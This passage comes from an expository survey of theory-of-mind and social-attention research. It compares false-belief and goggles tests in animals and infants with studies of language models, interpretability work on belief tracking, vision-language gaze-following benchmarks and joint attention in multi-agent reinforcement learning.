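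Matched controls are not enough if a model can get the answer from the wording alone. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 192 items, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions vary which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a system that always names the last location it read about scores 50% on both true and false beliefs. They also vary whether the final sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or goes to get it, because that verb alone can shift a model's answer. The object's starting location needs balancing too. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer "kitchen" only because forks are usually there. A second version should start with the fork in the bedroom.

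The stories also have to be new to the system. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked the publicly released training data for two families of models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found none of the stories in it. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check. Writing new stories helps, although a model may still have learned the general plot from hundreds of other stories.

Finally, the test should check the component skills separately. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same 192 passages to ask where the object was at the start and at the end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it. These questions test the situation model, which represents the basic facts of the scene. A system that gets them wrong may fail the belief question for reasons unrelated to belief.

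Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moved the object. That character knows where it is, so the correct answer is always the new location. OLMo 2 13B, the best model in their study on the belief questions, still leaned towards the old location when the *other* character had missed the move. It seems to have detected that the story involved a mistake without reliably linking the mistake to one character.

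### The logical problem and the goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk raised what philosophers call the logical problem, which better controls don't solve. Anything that changes whether a woman sees some food also changes something observable, such as whether an unobstructed line runs from her eyes to the food. A chimpanzee could therefore pass the test by following a rule about such lines.

In 1998 the psychologist Celia Heyes proposed a solution, now often called the goggles test. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from the outside except for the colour of the rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, one wearing each pair, and has to choose whose advice about hidden food to follow. Before this, it has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about how wearers behave. If it chooses correctly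 from the start, it has apparently used its own experience of seeing and not seeing to work out what another individual can see.

Researchers have since run versions of the test. In 2011 Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold and others one that looked the same but was see-through. Both groups then watched an actor wear such a blindfold while a puppet took a toy away. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one looked to where a mistaken actor would search. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar difference in great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Because both groups in each study saw the same kind of scene, no cue in the scene can explain the difference. But both studies measured anticipatory looks, and results from that method often failed to replicate in later studies with toddlers.

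Even a reliable pass would leave room for doubt. The philosopher Robert Lurz, among others, has objected that wearing the goggles may only teach the animal that the red pair blocks lines of sight. It could then apply the rule it already had about people with something opaque in front of their eyes. Or it may notice that it is clumsy in the red pair and expect other wearers to be clumsy too. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an animal might understand that others see but not connect this with its own experience.

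The goggles test still rules out the simplest cue rules, which an animal learns by watching others in the same situation. It doesn't rule out a rule that links the animal's own experience to another's behaviour, but such a rule is already closer to an idea of seeing than a rule about heads and screens. Lurz's objection seems to me harder to meet than the one about clumsiness, which a control could address with a visor that makes the wearer clumsy without blocking the view.

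An AI version would be easiest to run with an agent in a simulated world. The agent would first wear a red visor and a blue visor, one of which blanks out its visual input. The researcher would then show it a rival in each visor and see whether it expects only one to find the food. The agent must never have met another agent in a visor during training, so it could not be trained against copies of itself, a common practice, if the copies wore visors too. It would also have to keep what it learned from wearing the visors, in its weights or in some form of memory, without further rewards during the test. Unlike with animals, the researcher can start from two identical copies of the agent and swap the colours for one of them, so any difference between the copies must come from what they experienced.

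The visor test is much less suitable for a language model, which has no view to block. Telling the model that the red visor is opaque gives it the fact that the animal has to discover, and its training text already contains plenty about blindfolds. A vision-language model could receive a black image for the red visor and a clear one for the blue, followed by a photograph of someone wearing each. If each image were captioned with the visor that produced it, though, the model could work out which visor is opaque without treating either image as its own experience.

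### Altered false-belief items

Most tests of language models have instead altered a familiar story so that a learned pattern gives the wrong answer. In early 2023 Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the word for what she believes is in the bag.

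In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Each alteration should have changed the answer to what Sam believes is in the bag, but GPT-3.5 still favoured "chocolate". It assigned that answer a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

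Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would think the cat was still in its old place even when both containers were transparent, when the cat was sitting on them instead of in them, or when Mark had phoned him about the move. It gave "basket" a probability of 99% when asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. In the story, neither man knows what happened while he was away, so a careful reader might wonder whether the cat had moved again, but would have no reason to choose the basket.

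For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported an error there too, which he traced to an extra space in the prompt. If an extra space can reverse a result, a test with only one item is unreliable.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorised answers, despite its score of over 99%. This argument is persuasive if the machine failed because it lacks a general method. But a machine could also fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't understand that people can see through transparent plastic.

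Shapira and colleagues turned these alterations into a larger set of 183 questions on 40 stories. In the stories where an object moves, the GPT-4 of March 2023 got 97.5% of the standard false-belief items right and 0% of those with transparent containers. It also got 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, had managed 66.7% and 71.4% on these two kinds of alteration. Newer models had thus become better at the standard story and worse at recognising when it no longer applied, which is what one would expect from a strengthening habit of naming the old location. (Clever Hans, in the paper's title, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unintended cues.)

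*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) looked for the step at which the models went wrong. It used the transparent-container story and spelled out one inference at a time, with 20 answers to each of 14 scenarios. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 began at about 20% correct. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Saying that the character looked at it raised the score to 40%, and saying that she looked at it and recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Control sentences raised it less, to 27% if she recognised what the label said and to 56% if she "visualizes" the contents.

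Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that spelling out implications about the world removes many of the errors on Ullman's items. This partly defends the models, since their belief reasoning may have been fine once they had the right facts. But inferring that someone who looks at something knows what it is also belongs to social modelling. On this reading, GPT-4 could handle the later step in the standard story but was weak at an earlier one, which is the kind of separation that claims about stages describe. The result isn't conclusive, because a sentence saying that the person recognises the contents nearly states the answer.

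In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested later models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote a new task for each of Ullman's alterations, since the models could have seen his originals in training. Reasoning models coped consistently better with changes to the prompts and tasks, so the failures reported in 2023 don't describe current models.

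De Haan and colleagues attribute the gains to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that they have learned a new way of reasoning about minds. Their comparison can't settle this, because Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely. The other comparisons also involve differences in training and size.

### Right or wrong for other reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people. Others mean that it uses the same computation as people to infer what an agent thinks from what the agent does. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition,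 but this would not show that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues are especially concerned about "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the items it failed. The model then improves on each new set of altered items without learning a general method. Ullman had already apologised in a footnote that his own paper was likely to contribute to this problem. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

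A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Harder alterations demand more memory, physical reasoning and careful reading, and people also do worse on them, though not as badly as the models did. Someone watching a puppet show can ignore the label on a bag, but someone reading the same scene assumes that the writer mentioned the label for a reason. One of Shapira and colleagues' stories introduces a false label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which invites the reader to expect a confused character. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what else each task requires, test for it separately, and measure how people do instead of assuming they get everything right.

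Some researchers would prefer to test a system's computation rather than its behaviour. This is a high standard, since psychologists do not agree on what computation humans use. People may apply a theory of how minds work, simulate others using their own decision-making, or rely on a more direct link from visible features. A weaker requirement is enough to distinguish the stages. A system attributes beliefs if it represents what an agent takes to be true and uses that to predict the agent's behaviour, even if it does so differently from humans.

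### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can read and change the computation a language model performs between the story and the answer, unlike with a chimpanzee. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers representing what the model has computed at that point.

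The simplest method is a probe. A researcher records the model's activations h for many stories and finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when Maxi is mistaken and negative when he isn't. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two cases. But that information may only be whether Maxi was out of the room, and the model may never use it.

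An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the model's activations while it is running and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and colleagues that used both methods. Simple probes could read the belief states of different agents, and changing those representations substantially changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind tasks. This is better evidence than a probe alone, though it doesn't explain how the model gets from the story to the answer.

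Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole route, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob, or Carla, believes one of the containers holds. According to their account, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first.
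2. At the token for "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle alongside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it looks back for the token with matching marks and retrieves "first drink".
4. It looks back again to find which word was the first drink, and answers "beer".

The researchers call each retrieval a "lookback". The best evidence for it comes from moving activations between two stories. In one, beer is the first drink and coffee, the correct answer, is the second. In the other, the drinks are different and the correct answer is tea, the first drink. If the researchers copy the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52, the model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink". After layer 56 the same operation produces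 "tea", so by then the activation holds the word itself.

Other stories state who can watch whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. The model appears to mark this sentence and later use the mark to retrieve information about the person observed. Copying activations from a story in which a character can watch into one in which he can't changes the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying only the visibility sentence's activations works in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those of the question and answer tokens works after layer 31. Between those layers, the change requires copying both, as it would if the model were matching the sentence against the question there.

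The evidence from Prakash and colleagues is limited because they analysed only stories for which the model had answered correctly, and they told it in the prompt that a character forms a belief only by acting or watching. When they added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models they studied could consistently handle who had watched whom.

### Registration or belief?

The stored combination of Bob, the bottle and beer looks a lot like a registration, which links an agent, an object and a place. A drink isn't a place, but Butterfill and Apperly allow that registrations might include other properties. But if nobody watches anyone else, Bob believes the bottle contains whatever he put in it, so a situation model would be enough to answer questions about his belief. Prakash and colleagues think that lookbacks serve in-context reasoning in general, and earlier studies found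 similar ways of keeping track of objects in stories that had nothing to do with belief.

The stories about who can watch whom do require something more, but it may be less than registration. No character in them has a false belief, and for anyone who missed an action, the right answer is "unknown". When Bob does watch Carla, the model seems to retrieve her mark, which would lead it to her entry for the cup, though Prakash and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. If they are right, the model doesn't need to keep a separate version of the facts for Bob, because it can give him access to the true one. This is close to Martin and Santos's awareness relation, which can link an agent only to true information.

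A preliminary check used stories from another collection, BigToM, in which characters have false beliefs. Copying activations between the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story switched Llama's answer from one version's to the other's, at roughly the same layers as before. Something in the model must therefore make it answer with a state of affairs that no longer holds, which a registration can do but an awareness relation cannot. However, the model stored the information in different parts of its activations in the two collections, so it is unclear whether it used one mechanism or two similar ones.

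None of these experiments distinguishes registration from belief. A test that did would need a story in which a character knows one object under two descriptions without realising it, like Mia with her carrot and the bunny. A researcher could check whether the model keeps one entry or two for the toy, and whether copying the entry for the carrot changes its answers about the bunny. If changing one always changed the other, the model would be tracking registrations.

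The logical problem also applies to a model's activations, because one that seems to represent "Bob sees the cup" might represent only "the text says that Bob can observe Carla". Hu and colleagues warn that researchers who look inside a model must still define what they are looking for. One useful experiment would give Bob the same information in several ways: he watches through a window, a friend tells him, or he finds the cup himself. Researchers would then copy the resulting activation from one story into another and ask the model where Bob will go, what he will say and whether a lie would fool him. If the same internal state appeared however Bob got the information, and copying it changed all these answers, a separate rule for each cue would no longer be a plausible explanation.

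## Can AI systems work out where someone is looking?

Gaze following is one of the first social abilities that infants acquire, and roboticists were reproducing it more than twenty years ago. *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (Nagai, Hosoda and Asada, 2003) describes a robot that learned it without a teacher. The robot looked at a person's face, turned towards whatever caught its attention, and checked whether it had found an object. Often the object wasn't the one the person was looking at. But a face turned to the left goes with objects on the left more reliably than with objects elsewhere, so over many attempts the wrong pairings should drop out as statistical outliers, leaving a link between a face's appearance and how far to turn.

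Nagai later combined two kinds of visual information in *Motion Information Accelerates Learning of Joint Attention*. An outline of the face gives the exact direction of a person's gaze but is hard to interpret. The movement of the face as the gaze shifts gives only a rough direction, but a robot can learn from it more easily.

In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) proposed that infants learn in a similar way. The simulated infant in their computational model gets a reward for looking at faces and interesting objects, but the reward falls as it keeps looking at the same thing. When the reward from its mother's face has fallen enough, it looks somewhere else. If it happens to look where she is looking, it is more likely to see something interesting, and this reward gradually teaches it to follow her gaze. The model learns when to look away separately from where to look.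 Richardson and Thomas (2006) note in a commentary that very different faults in the model can hold back gaze following in similar ways, so a low score on a gaze test isn't enough to identify the fault behind it.

The infant in the model can learn all this with only a cue rule that links the angle of a face to a place worth looking at. It needs no idea of seeing, and would learn just as well from a desk lamp that tended to swing towards interesting things.

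Infants may learn partly in this way. A robot trained by reinforcement had led researchers to expect that twelve-month-olds would follow a gaze more accurately from side to side than up and down, and they do. But they don't follow everything that turns. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) showed 83 infants of that age either an adult stranger or a soft, brown, dog-sized object. The stranger or object then turned 45 degrees to one side. Infants tended to look the same way as the object if it had a face, or if it had responded to what they did, even without a face. A rule about turning heads would not cover the faceless object, but a rule about anything that responds to the infant would.

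### When the head and the eyes disagree

Vision-language models get no reward for following someone's gaze. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested whether they learn to do it anyway. They took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table, looking at one of two, three or four objects. Each model had to choose the object he was looking at from a list, and was given every photograph with 16 different wordings of the question.

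In some photographs, the man held his head however he liked. In others, he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the rest, he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to each of the other objects in turn. Photographs taken while his head stayed still differed only in where his eyes pointed, so a model that ignored his eyes should give the same answer for each.

This table gives the results for the photographs in which he held his head naturally. GazeLLE is a vision model built to locate what people are looking at, and Moondream2 is a small vision-language model with a gaze-detection function.

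| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from 59 people who saw photographs from a pilot study, which Zhang and colleagues consider about equally hard. If we assume everyone guesses when they can't tell, people worked out the answer in about 88%, 82% and 68% of cases, compared with 28%, 19% and 8% for GPT-5.2. In a preliminary round, 94 of 111 earlier vision-language models did not score reliably above chance.

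The models used some information from the man, because they did worse when the objects were closer together, as anyone judging a direction would. But they relied too much on his head. GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when his head and eyes pointed the same way and 28% when they didn't. In 58% of the sets in which only his eyes moved, it gave the same answer for every photograph, compared with about 20% expected by chance. With three or four widely spaced objects, it chose the object his head faced in 62% of the cases where it chose either that object or the one his eyes were on.

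Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers moved away from the head's direction as the eyes did. They classified GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-30B and GazeLLE as "head-only" because their answers did not reliably move. They classified GPT-4o, InternLM-XComposer2 and Moondream2 as "head-dominant" because their answers moved somewhat towards the eyes' direction but stayed closer to the head's. GLM-4.6V responded to the eyes but fitted neither description. No model behaved as if it could locate both targets accurately and the only difficulty was which one the question meant.

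The "head-only" label may not fully fit GPT-5.2. Its answers shifted slightly with the man's eyes when the objects were far apart (p = .028), and the effect averaged over all spacings narrowly missed significance (p = .054). The model also did better when the camera showed him from the front than in profile. People show the same pattern, possibly because eyes are easier to read from the front.

Reliance on the head can't explain most of GPT-5.2's errors either. A model that judged head direction perfectly and ignored the eyes would score 100% on photographs where the two agreed and 0% where they conflicted. GPT-5.2 scored 45% and 28%, which looks more like frequent guessing with a weak preference for the head. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GazeLLE on part of their collection, and its scores of 63% and 16% are much closer to those of a model that uses only the head. The paper's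 title therefore fits GazeLLE, which isn't a vision-language model, better than it fits GPT-5.2.

Several simpler explanations do not account for the gap between models and people. Listing the objects from left to right in the question should help a model that struggles to match names to objects, but it improved GPT-5.2's accuracy by only two percentage points. Instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight made almost no difference to any model. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2, and people had managed with small ones. GPT-5.2 also failed on more than half of the photographs in which the head alone gave the answer, so finding something as small as an eye can't be its only problem.

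### How infants and apes use the head

Infants also start by relying on the head. In *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) tested 96 infants by having an adult turn her head towards a target with her eyes open or closed. Nine-month-olds followed the turn about equally often in both cases, but ten- and eleven-month-olds followed it more often when her eyes were open. Great apes seem to rely on the head for longer. Michael Tomasello and colleagues found in 2007 that apes mostly followed an experimenter's head, while infants of 12 and 18 months mostly followed his eyes.

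A preference for the head is therefore not unique to AI systems. It makes sense for any learner, because a head is large and usually points roughly where its owner is looking. Even the older infants in Brooks and Meltzoff's study might have learned only that following a head with closed eyes rarely leads to anything interesting. This rule would be better than following the head alone, but it would not require them to understand that people cannot see with their eyes closed.

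GPT-5.2 resembles nine-month-olds only loosely. The infants could follow a head but failed to take account of the eyes, whereas GPT-5.2 was poor at both. The models also showed no sign of developing as infants do, because neither release date nor size predicted accuracy in the preliminary round. However, that round took place before GPT-5.2 came out, and some later models have done better on other photographs.

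### Can better training data fix it?

Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training data. Few of the images show the eyes clearly, and in most of those that do, the head probably points the same way as the eyes. A model can therefore do well without learning to use the eyes. Infants have much more reason to learn, because they constantly deal with people whose next action may depend on what they are looking at.

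To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained GazeLLE further on 70% of their photographs, including those from the pilot, and held back 20% for the final test. When the man's head and eyes pointed in different directions, its accuracy rose from 15.65% (below chance) to 34.15% (above chance), averaged over five training runs. When they pointed the same way, it rose from 62.82% to 70.00%. The gain was much larger when they differed, as expected if the model had begun to use the eyes. But accuracy rose even more, by about 22 percentage points, on the pilot photographs, in which nobody had deliberately pointed the head and eyes in different directions.

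The experiment shows that a network of the same design can learn to rely less on head direction when its training data change. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.2, which is a different kind of system and whose training data are not public. The photographs in the final test also showed the same people, rooms and objects as those in training. GazeLLE got about 98% of its training photographs right, so it may have partly memorised how these people look when they glance at each object. Its 34% is still far below what people achieve, though a few hundred photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions may be too few to learn from.

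GazeLLE's original weakness is surprising because it does so well on GazeFollow, a standard collection of more than 120,000 internet photographs. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the predicted and actual gaze directions as they appear in the image. GazeLLE's average error on GazeFollow was 11.6 degrees, compared with 11.0 for a human. Yet it found the right one of four objects on Zhang and colleagues' table only 47% of the time, while people managed 76%.

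Part of the explanation is that internet photographs contain many contextual clues. A footballer is usually looking at the ball, and a man with a phone in his hand is usually looking at the phone. The direction of the head narrows the possibilities further, often to one. The objects on the table were all equally likely targets, so context didn't help. Small errors also matter less on GazeFollow, where a prediction slightly to one side of the target gets nearly full marks. With four objects in a row, the same error can land on the neighbouring object. GazeLLE had also been trained on GazeFollow, so the kinds of scene in that test were familiar.

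GazeFollow thus contains too few cases in which the simpler method gives the wrong answer. A false-belief test without a true-belief control has the same weakness.

### Newer models on internet photographs

Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues tested more recent vision-language models on EyeVLM, a benchmark they introduced in May 2026. In its gaze-following task, a model receives an image and the position of one person's head, and must predict the point the person is looking at. The average error over 1,000 GazeFollow items was 11.0 degrees for the best specialised system, 16.4 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. The open models had larger errors, at 24.3 degrees for Qwen3-VL-32B and 29.9 for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

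The prompt strongly affected these results. With a plain request, Qwen3-VL-8B's error on the full GazeFollow test was 48.5 degrees. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the error to 36.2 degrees, and adding two worked examples reduced it to 30.7. Zhang and colleagues told models to answer with a single letter, so GPT-5.2 might have done better on their photographs if it had written out its reasoning.

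The format of the answer doesn't explain the errors. When Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues divided each image into four quarters and asked Qwen3-VL-8B which one contained the target, it chose correctly only 29.6% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. They did not ask the model to reason step by step in this test.

Further training helped far more than better prompts. Training on GazeFollow cut Qwen3-VL-8B's error from 30.7 to 14.5 degrees. Even 1,000 examples cut it to 25.4, and 50,000 cut it to 16.0. Much of the improvement carried over to two collections of video frames that the model had not trained on. This fits the view that general training data contain too little about gaze. But training on internet photographs may mainly teach a model to judge head direction more accurately, as it seems to have done for GazeLLE, so a lower error on such photographs does not guarantee that the model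 has learned to use the eyes.

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether models can name what someone is looking at and whether they can give the direction. It converts GazeFollow's annotations into 489,000 questions and answers, including questions about the object, its coordinates and which of eight directions the person is looking in. GPT-5 was the best commercial model at describing the object but had the largest error in direction, at 44.8 degrees, compared with about 90 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 28.8. Qwen3-VL-8B, once trained on the whole collection, had an error of 7.7 degrees on the same sample. These errors aren't comparable with EyeVLM's, because the answers allow only eight directions.

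A model can also learn to name the object someone is looking at without learning to judge direction well. In *VL4Gaze*, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained only on questions about objects described them almost as well as a version trained on all the questions, scoring 59 against 61 for overlap with the reference wording. But its error in direction was 39 degrees, compared with 9 for the other version. It may have been inferring the object from the scene, as someone could guess that a man at a laptop is looking at the screen. Or it may have had the information about direction but not learned to express it as one of the eight directions.

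The object scores also call for caution. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the reference descriptions and rated the answers. With training on the full collection, its ratings rose only from 0.56 to 0.64, while the answers' overlap in wording with the descriptions rose from 37 to 61. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from copying the style of the descriptions.

Google's models were the best general-purpose systems at locating gaze in both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues left Gemini 3 Pro out of their main study because of its strict usage limits, so their controlled photographs don't show whether it would still lead when a person's head points away from what they are looking at.

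### Eye contact and shared attention

EyeVLM also tests three judgements about pairs of people: whether one is looking at the other, whether they are looking at each other, and whether they are sharing attention. Sharing attention here means only that both people are looking at the same thing, while joint attention also requires mutual awareness.

The three right-hand columns of the table below give F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The right answer is "yes" for half of the pairs in each test, so a model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.667.

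| | Error in gaze direction | Looking at the other person | Looking at each other | Sharing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised system | 11.0° | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.817 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.769 | 0.879 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.706 | 0.804 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on each task | 14.2° | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.723 |
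| Always "yes" | – | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

GPT-5.4 makes twice as large an error as the specialised system when estimating gaze direction, but it detects eye contact almost as well. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are much closer to specialised systems on social judgements than on locating gaze. This seems to be the reverse of what one would expect, since an observer should need to know where two people are looking to tell whether they are looking at the same thing.

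For shared attention, most of this reversal disappears when the scores are compared with those of a model that always answers "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B scores below that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.06 above it, and the specialised system 0.15 above it. In a separate check on the full test set, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.537 with the image on a measure of how well its confidence separated true cases from false ones, where chance is about 0.5. A language model given only the question and the positions of the two heads got the same score. The published F1 score and share of "yes" answers imply that Qwen3-VL-8B was right about shared attention in only 56% of cases.

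The test of shared attention is also narrow, because its annotations cover only cases in which both people are looking at a third person's head. They leave out cases in which two people look at the same object, such as a cup or a toy.

The results were different for eye contact, which Qwen3-VL-8B judged correctly about 76% of the time by the same calculation. It did far better with the image than without. But a model could often judge eye contact from rough head direction, without an accurate sense of gaze, because two people whose heads face each other at close range are usually making eye contact. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that language models may also know how people behave in different social situations, which would help them interpret a picture of an interview or a family meal. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved gaze following but did not help with eye contact, as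 one might expect if the model was relying on a general impression of the scene.

Other systems do follow the expected order, with gaze first and shared attention second. GazeLLE is not trained to make social judgements, but researchers can use it to judge shared attention by comparing the points where it predicts two people are looking. Its larger version scored 0.775 on the full set of frames from television shows, better than Gemini's 0.726 on a sample of the same frames. On videos of children it scored only 0.614, which is worse than always answering "yes". An error about where either person is looking can make the judgement wrong.

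Training Qwen3-VL-8B jointly on gaze following and questions about pairs of people had little effect on its gaze following. Adding the questions changed its error from 14.4 to 14.7 degrees on GazeFollow, from 18.1 to 19.7 on the television frames, and from 13.1 to 12.5 on the videos of children. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues trained each version only once, so these small differences could be due to chance. The jointly trained version scored higher on shared attention in the children's videos, 0.803 compared with 0.729, but it had also trained for ten times as many steps. Both versions had also learned gaze following, so the comparison can't show whether gaze following helped with shared attention.

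A better test would apply Zhang and colleagues' method to two people. Suppose two friends sit facing each other across a table, but one is looking past the other at a clock. A model that reads their eyes would answer that they aren't making eye contact, while one that relies on the direction of their heads, or on what friends at a table usually do, would answer that they are.

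## Can trained agents share attention and reference with a partner?

Two friends can look at the same clock without either noticing where the other is looking. If one nods at it and the other jumps up because they are late, they are attending to it together. Kovač and colleagues, who built a set of simulated social tasks called the SocialAI School, follow Tomasello in dividing joint attention into triangulation and recursiveness. Triangulation means that both partners attend to the same external thing. Recursiveness means that both are aware of sharing attention and each is aware of the other's awareness.

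Some cases fall between these two. Suppose Ann is watching a dog, and Ben, behind her, is watching both the dog and Ann. Ann sees his reflection in her phone and can tell that he is watching the dog too, but he doesn't realise that she has noticed him. Each knows that the other is watching the dog, which is enough for joint attention as defined here but not for Tomasello, because Ben doesn't know that Ann knows he is watching it. The difference has mattered little for AI so far, because most experiments don't even establish that one agent is aware of what the other is attending to.

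Psychologists usually measure joint attention by counting how often a child looks back and forth between an adult and an object, or tries to draw the adult's attention to something. Malinda Carpenter and colleagues used such measures in 1998 and found that infants playing with their mothers spent steadily more time in joint attention between 9 and 12 months of age. But looking back and forth is weaker evidence of joint attention than it seems, because the simulated infant in Triesch and colleagues' model of gaze following would also do it, just because it habituates to whatever it is looking at.

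| What the partners have in common | Behaviour that counts as evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Both attend to the same thing | Both look at it or act on it | Each finds it interesting for its own reasons |
| Each is aware of the other's attention | Looking back and forth, or acting differently when the partner looks elsewhere | Boredom with each target in turn, or a rule linking the partner's gaze to an action |
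| Both know that they are sharing attention | Showing the partner something and waiting for a response, or relying only on signals meant for oneself | A learned routine, such as making eye contact before a reward |

### Rewarding agents for matching attention

An agent that receives a picture of its whole simulated world doesn't need to look around. It may still have attention in the machine-learning sense, which is a set of weights that determine how much each part of the picture influences its next action. If the network gives location x a relevance score s(x), the weight on that location is e^s(x) divided by the sum of e^s over all locations. The weights add up to 1 and form a map of what the agent is attending to. Other agents cannot see this map unless a programmer passes it to them.

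Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, penalized agents for having different attention maps. At each step, they compared every pair of agents' maps using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two maps are identical and largest when they have no location in common. They then lowered every agent's reward in proportion to the sum of these divergences. The penalty was zero at the start of training, when attention is mostly noise, and grew over many rounds.

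In one game, an agent could collect berries worth one point, or two agents could catch a stag worth five points to each. To catch it, one agent had to stand beside the stag while the other collected it. Only the agents with the extra reward learned to do this, and the others collected berries instead. The reward also helped when agents had to gather at one of several landmarks. It didn't help in a game where agents were supposed to collect the same coins as each other, probably because they lost nothing by picking up the wrong coin and could do well by taking the nearest one.

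Lee and colleagues suggest that agents attending to the same thing are more likely to try the right actions at the same time. Suppose two untrained agents each go for the stag 10% of the time. They will both go for it only 1% of the time if they act independently, but 10% of the time if their attempts always coincide. In the second case, they will discover much sooner that the stag is worth catching.

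The reward also helped beginners learn from an expert in a task that one agent could do alone. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and complete several further steps in order. Matching the expert's attention presumably drew the beginners' attention to whatever mattered for the next step.

An agent can do all of this without knowing what its partner is attending to. The reward depended on the partner's map, but the agent never received that map. It could earn the reward by learning which objects are generally worth attending to, as long as its partner learned the same. In terms of the table above, these agents had something like triangulation without awareness. Lee and colleagues say the mechanism is not directly equivalent to human joint attention.

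### How a private code develops

Agents that train together can also coordinate through habits that nobody else shares. This is easiest to see in a referential game, where a speaker has to get a listener to pick out an object. Suppose that the objects are a cup and a key, and that the speaker can send only the meaningless syllables "ba" and "du". Each round has four steps:

1. The computer chooses the cup or the key as the target and tells only the speaker.
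2. The speaker sends "ba" or "du".
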